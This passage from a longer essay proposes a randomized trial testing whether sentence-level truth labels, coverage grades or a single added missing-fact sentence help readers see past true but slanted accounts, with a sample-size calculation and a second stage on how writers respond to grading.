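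A trial could test this directly. Researchers would choose about 40 subjects on which the facts are now well established, such as the effects of a drug or the results of a new road. For each one, a panel would write down eight questions that matter to readers, before anyone wrote the accounts. Writers would then produce three versions of equal length, all containing only true sentences:

- a fair version;
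- a version that leaves out an important fact;
- a version that mentions the fact but buries it among trivial ones.

Each reader would see four accounts on different subjects. The researchers would assign readers at random to one of six groups.

| Group | What readers see with each account |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing extra |
| 2 | "True" beside every sentence |
| 3 | A grade for accuracy beside every sentence |
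| 4 | "Fair" or "misleading" for the whole account |
| 5 | Grades from 0 to 10 for the account's coverage and proportion |
| 6 | One sentence stating the most important fact that the account omits or buries |

If the fifth group did better than the third, that might be because someone had judged the whole account, not because they had used a scale. The fourth group is essential because comparing it with the fifth would separate these explanations.

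The assessors would see the full evidence but not the panel's questions, so they couldn't write grades to fit the questions. At least two assessors would grade each account separately, which would show how well they agree. Readers would give probabilities for the answers before and after reading, and a scoring rule would determine their pay.

Researchers should report the results for fair and slanted accounts separately. A warning label might improve beliefs about the slanted accounts only by making readers suspicious of everything, and they would then learn less from the fair ones. Researchers should also publish a separate score for each question.

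The example of the doctor and his patient suggests what to expect. The doctor's silence about bleeding left her with a logarithmic score of 3.00 on that question, where lower is better. A coverage grade of 2 out of 10 might persuade her to infer nothing from the silence, which would bring her score back to 1.10. But she can't learn the bleeding rate from the grade. If the doctor added one sentence giving the rate, her score could fall to 0.

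So the sixth group would probably do best, at least when one missing fact matters far more than the rest. Grades might be more useful to someone who hasn't yet decided what to read. To test that, researchers could show readers the grades for two accounts of the same subject, let them choose one, and compare their beliefs with those of readers who chose without grades.

The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose readers' average quadratic scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a difference of 0.02 between two groups would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 readers in each group, or 5,400 altogether. They would need more if scores varied a lot from one subject to another.

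A second stage could test how grading changes what people write. New writers would get a bonus for moving readers towards one conclusion, and would know in advance which of the six treatments their accounts would receive. If a low coverage grade could lose them the bonus, some might include the awkward fact. Others might learn to mention every fact the assessors look for, but as dully as possible.
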